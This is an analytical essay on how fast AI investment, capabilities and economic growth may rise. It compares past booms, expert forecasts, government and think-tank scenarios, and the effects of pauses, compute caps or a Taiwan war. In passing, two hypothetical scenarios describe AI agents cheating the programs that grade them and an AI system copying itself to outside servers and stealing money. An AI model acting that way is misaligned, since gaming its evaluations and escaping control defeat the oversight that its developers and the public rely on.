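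Investment by US telecoms companies peaked at slightly more than 1% of GDP in 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and many believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, although it was doubling about once a year. Prices for capacity collapsed, lenders withdrew and several large companies went bankrupt. Investment fell by about half within three years, but internet use kept growing, partly because so much cheap cable was available.

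Spending on AI data centres was about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026, close to the peak for telecoms but far below the peak for railways. An economy can evidently put several per cent of its output into one technology before the profits are certain. Seven per cent of world output would be a little over $8 trillion a year, roughly the cost of the largest AI cluster in 2034 if recent trends continued.

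Trains and cables show that investment in a technology can halve within a few years without ending its spread. Two cases are too few to show how likely this is for AI, especially since both are famous partly because the technology eventually succeeded. They also provide little evidence about the scenario in which AI growth accelerates, because neither trains nor cables could replace most of the workers needed to build more of them.

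A collapse would probably do more damage to AI, because chips become outdated much faster than track or cable. Suppose companies buy 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of chips in successive years, and each chip lasts five years, so they end up with 31 units. If purchases then fall to 8 units a year and stay there, the stock peaks at 48 after three years and later drops to 40. With track that lasts for decades, the same purchases would bring the stock to 71 after five years, and it would keep growing. Better chips would offset some of the decline, but AI companies would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain their computing power, while a bankrupt railway could leave its successor a working line.

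## What forecasters expect, and what deliberate pauses would change

Past booms and growth curves can't show how likely each branch is, so the available probabilities come from people's judgement. Some forecasters estimate when AI could do certain kinds of work, and others estimate how fast the economy will grow. The two kinds of forecast are hard to reconcile. Most of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

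### When AI could do all cognitive work

In October 2026, Todd of 80,000 Hours put a 40% probability on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years. He gave 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI doesn't learn open-ended work and the economy can't produce enough compute to change that for decades. Todd warns that his numbers can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. Only the long scenario clearly belongs to the slow branch, and his estimate implies that its probability is below 30%.

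The fast scenario partly assumes that a trend will continue. In September 2026, AI could complete tasks of about three hours on METR's tests with 80% reliability. If that length keeps doubling every four months, AI will reach month-long tasks in August 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach them in early 2030, when the supply of chips and research staff may already be growing more slowly.

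80,000 Hours also reports the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, which builds detailed models of AI progress. The group expects an "automated coder" around 2027–2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. It estimates that AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive, and that this gain would reach 20-fold in 2028 if the trend continued. In its model, a 20-fold gain noticeably speeds up AI research. But the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report has not sped up the company's progress nearly as much, so a 20-fold gain might speed up research less than the model predicts.

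In their Epoch AI conversation of September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman estimated when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people. Edelman said 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla said 2034, because the tasks left over in 2030 might take another hundredfold increase in training compute, which developers could reach by then.

That would require compute to grow 3.2-fold a year after 2030. If it grew by only 50% a year, as 80,000 Hours thinks possible once lithography machines become scarce, the hundredfold increase would take until 2041. Under Edelman's rule for construction times, with chips improving 30% a year, it would take until about 2036. Sevilla's date therefore fits a mild slowdown but not a severe one.

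Both dates are also modes, meaning the single most likely outcome. Sevilla sees more ways for AI to fall behind this path than to get ahead of it, and puts his median perhaps a decade later, around 2044. That almost matches the median in Erdil's 2025 essay on multi-decade timelines, which was about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Anyone who compared Sevilla's 2034 with Erdil's 2045 would see a large disagreement where there is hardly any. (Edelman thinks her own median is closer to her mode.)

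| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI can do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | Transform the economy or science | 40% within a few years, 30% later but before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | As reported in October 2026 | Beat experts at almost all cognitive tasks | 1–3 years after an automated coder in 2027–2030 |
| Sevilla | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as people | Mode 2034, median perhaps 2044 |
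| Edelman | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as people | 2035, 90% interval 2027 to 2045 or 2050 |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | Median around 2045 |

80,000 Hours calls Erdil's essay probably the most influential case against AGI in the near term, but notes that he still expects AI to transform society. One might expect a date around 2045 if growth in inputs slows and AI needs much more compute. If compute grew by 50% a year from 2030 to 2045, it would rise about 440-fold, roughly as much as it would in five and a half years if it tripled annually.

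There are other reasons to expect AGI to arrive late. AI may need years of real-world data to learn some jobs, and it may not learn most jobs until researchers find a way for it to keep learning while it works. Research may also have to wait for what people learn on the job, which would weaken the software loop. 80,000 Hours thinks AI developers can eventually overcome most such obstacles, but that the obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

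Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too cautious. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI's score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached the top of the scale by September 2026. Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would probably solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, with some human guidance. 80,000 Hours credits AI with solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by October 2026.

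These surprises are a good reason to expect AI to master coding and mathematics earlier. They are weaker evidence that it will master all cognitive work earlier, because computers can check a proof far more easily than a business strategy, and the dates in the table depend on the last tasks AI masters.

### What growth to expect from capable AI

Karger and colleagues, mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a survey about AI and the US economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

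Karger and colleagues report that the economists gave a 47% probability to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, if progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, and the median AI expert expects 3.7% and 5.3%.

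The table shows what the different rates would mean if they lasted for 20 years, from a starting output of 100.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Typical long-run baseline | 1.7% | 140 |
| Median in every group | 2.5% | 164 |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 199 |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 5.3% | 281 |
| Sevilla and Edelman, once AI can do all cognitive tasks | 10% | 673 |
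| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 19,005 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. AI that surpasses people at many tasks still leaves some for people to do, and a few remaining tasks can limit growth across the whole economy. But the rapid scenario also includes physical work, which Sevilla and Edelman's 10% does not require. So the economists are more pessimistic about growth, even though their scenario is more ambitious in one respect.

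In the weak-links model, the economists would be right only if firms adopted AI slowly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth requires machines to take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year on top of the historical 1.7%. Twenty years after AI had surpassed people at much of their work, machines would have taken over about 43% of the tasks that people do today, compared with 29% at the historical pace.

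The survey's employment forecasts support the same conclusion. If progress is rapid, the experts expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute only about half of that fall to AI. AI's effect could be this limited if customers and regulators insist on human workers, or if AI stays unreliable at the tasks that matter most. Such a small effect would be much less likely if AI could do nearly every job for less than a worker's wage.

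The 2.5% forecast also does not show how much average expected growth depends on the unlikely case of rapid progress. If rapid progress brought 30% growth instead of 3.3%, a 14% chance of it would raise the average by 3.7 percentage points but would hardly move a median forecast. The 2.5% figure describes the middle of the range, so firms and governments can reasonably use it for next year's budget, but it is a poor guide to whether growth could accelerate.

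### How planners picture a plateau and a take-off

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to test their policies against. It gives no probabilities and assumes the UK government does not intervene. In the scenario closest to the slow branch, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of compute and specialised data and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code and speeds up AI research but can't fully automate it. Share prices fall in 2028, and AI adds very little to growth. If firms keep struggling to adopt AI, its long-run effect resembles that of computers in the 1990s.

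A second scenario, Open Frontier, has the same level of AI capability, but war and trade conflict cause the slowdown. Cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and AI still raises growth considerably. The Government Office for Science also pairs two scenarios in which AI can do most remote work by about 2030. In one, people keep their jobs and the economy grows by up to a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In the other, unemployment reduces consumer spending and profits flow abroad, which cancels nearly all the gain for Britain. Predicting a country's growth therefore takes more than a forecast of what AI can do.

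In the Take-Off scenario, automated research makes AI better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. By 2030, economic growth has only reached the level of the post-war boom, which Morningstar puts at about 4% a year for the United States. The British planners expect growth to become unprecedented only in the following decade, so the economic loop lags the software loop by years.

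*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, tells similar stories with invented companies. In its Plateau scenario, developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them, and investors lose patience. In 2027, the leading company bets on one last training run with five times as much compute as any before. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and the industry turns to small practical products. In the other, the run succeeds and investors return.

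As under Edelman's investment rule, the slow branch could therefore begin because investors withdrew too early, even if AI had no lasting technical limit.

The Take-off scenario, in the same collection, requires training compute to keep growing more than fivefold a year and early products to repay the investment. In this scenario, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall gain to 1.5-fold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, is slightly above the scenario's overall figure. In the Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, which did not happen. Events so far look more like the start of Take-off, but its assumption about compute looks doubtful, since Edelman expects growth in training runs to fall to threefold or less.

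### What a pause would stop

Todd's probabilities apply only "absent a major pause". If there were a one-in-four chance of such a pause in the next few years, and it always prevented the fast scenario, his 40% would fall to 30%. Sevilla and Edelman also leave politics out of their dates, though they expect governments to act. In the Epoch AI conversation, they predict that AI will dominate elections before 2030, and cite how quickly both US parties agreed on trillions of dollars of support during the pandemic.

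How long a pause delays AI depends on what it stops. Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If developers stop all training and research on algorithms for one year but keep installing the chips they have ordered, they resume with 2.5 times as many chips. They have lost only the year's progress in algorithms, which is worth about six and a half months of combined progress. If chip deliveries stop as well, they lose the full year. A pause of a few weeks at one company would delay AI very little, especially if its rivals carried on.

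Governments could also restrict the release of AI instead of its development. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, an AI system copies itself to outside servers and steals money. The US and China later ban companies from releasing more capable models but let them keep developing such models internally. This would weaken the economic loop, because companies could not sell their best products, but the software loop would keep running.

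In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and an international treaty lets licensed companies sell advanced systems. Economic growth rises to 4–5% a year in rich countries and later to 7% worldwide. In the other, AI keeps improving out of public view, and rivalry leads both governments to make exceptions to the ban on release in 2031. Such a ban could hold back growth for several years and then end in a sudden acceleration. How long the ban lasted would depend partly on whether companies could pay for research without new products to sell.

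A limit on training compute would also become less effective over time. Suppose governments capped every training run at 1e27 FLOP, a hundredth of the largest run that Epoch AI expects by 2030. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after 4.2 years a run at the cap would match a 1e29 FLOP run that used the algorithms available when the cap began. If the cap slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, this would take 11.4 years. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres.

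### When a delay becomes a lasting limit

AI's inputs could still grow quickly after a pause just before 2030. They have grown quickly because AI takes a rising share of the world's chips. If AI companies stopped buying chips, other customers would use that capacity, and AI could take it over later. ASML would also keep adding machines during the pause. A pause could therefore delay both automated research and the point at which chips run short, without much changing which is likely to come first.

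If the industry did not survive a pause, the pause could change whether AI growth later slows down or pays for its own acceleration. Chips that last five years would mostly be gone after a five-year halt in purchases. Investors who expected no revenue for years would put their money elsewhere, and suppliers would cancel new factories. A long pause would do far more of this damage if it had no agreed end than if it had a fixed date for resuming.

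Permanent rules about who may do certain work would be a different kind of limit. Suppose the law reserved for people a fifth of the tasks they do today, such as teaching, nursing and judging, and machines did all the others for free. Under the weak-links formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output could then rise only about tenfold further. That could still mean 12% growth a year for 20 years. Afterwards, growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the reserved tasks, however capable AI became.

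80,000 Hours doubts that even a huge regulatory crackdown would stop AI forever, because its military and economic advantages would be so large. This argument is strong for AI research and weapons, where a country that holds back may fall behind a rival, but weaker for schools and hospitals. A country could keep human teachers for generations without making itself vulnerable, though it would give up some income.

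### A war over Taiwan

A war could interrupt AI growth without anyone choosing to slow it down. 80,000 Hours cites a February 2025 estimate from the forecasting website Metaculus of a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, or roughly 6% a year. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of advanced AI chips. Todd thinks new factories in the US could restore the supply within a couple of years.

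That may be optimistic, because a new chip factory normally takes four to five years to build, although expanding existing plants would be faster. If the stock of AI chips would otherwise grow 2.3-fold a year, two years without deliveries would leave developers with less than a fifth of the chips they had expected, and four years with less than a twenty-fifth, even if none of the old chips failed.

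Developers could keep working with the chips they had, and a war might persuade governments to spend far more on AI. But those chips could become targets too. In the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario, China and the US attack each other's data centres after Taiwan's chip factories burn. In an alternative ending, the two countries avoid war and agree to pause some military AI programmes. Inspectors can't reliably tell ordinary commercial use from secret training, so governments also restrict commercial AI, and the economic growth from it stops.

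The effect on the branch would depend on how far AI research had advanced when the war began. If AI could already do most of that research and needed few large experiments, the surviving chips might keep the software loop going. If researchers still depended on ever larger experiments, progress would slow until new factories opened, and the economic loop would have to restart with fewer chips and more cautious investors.
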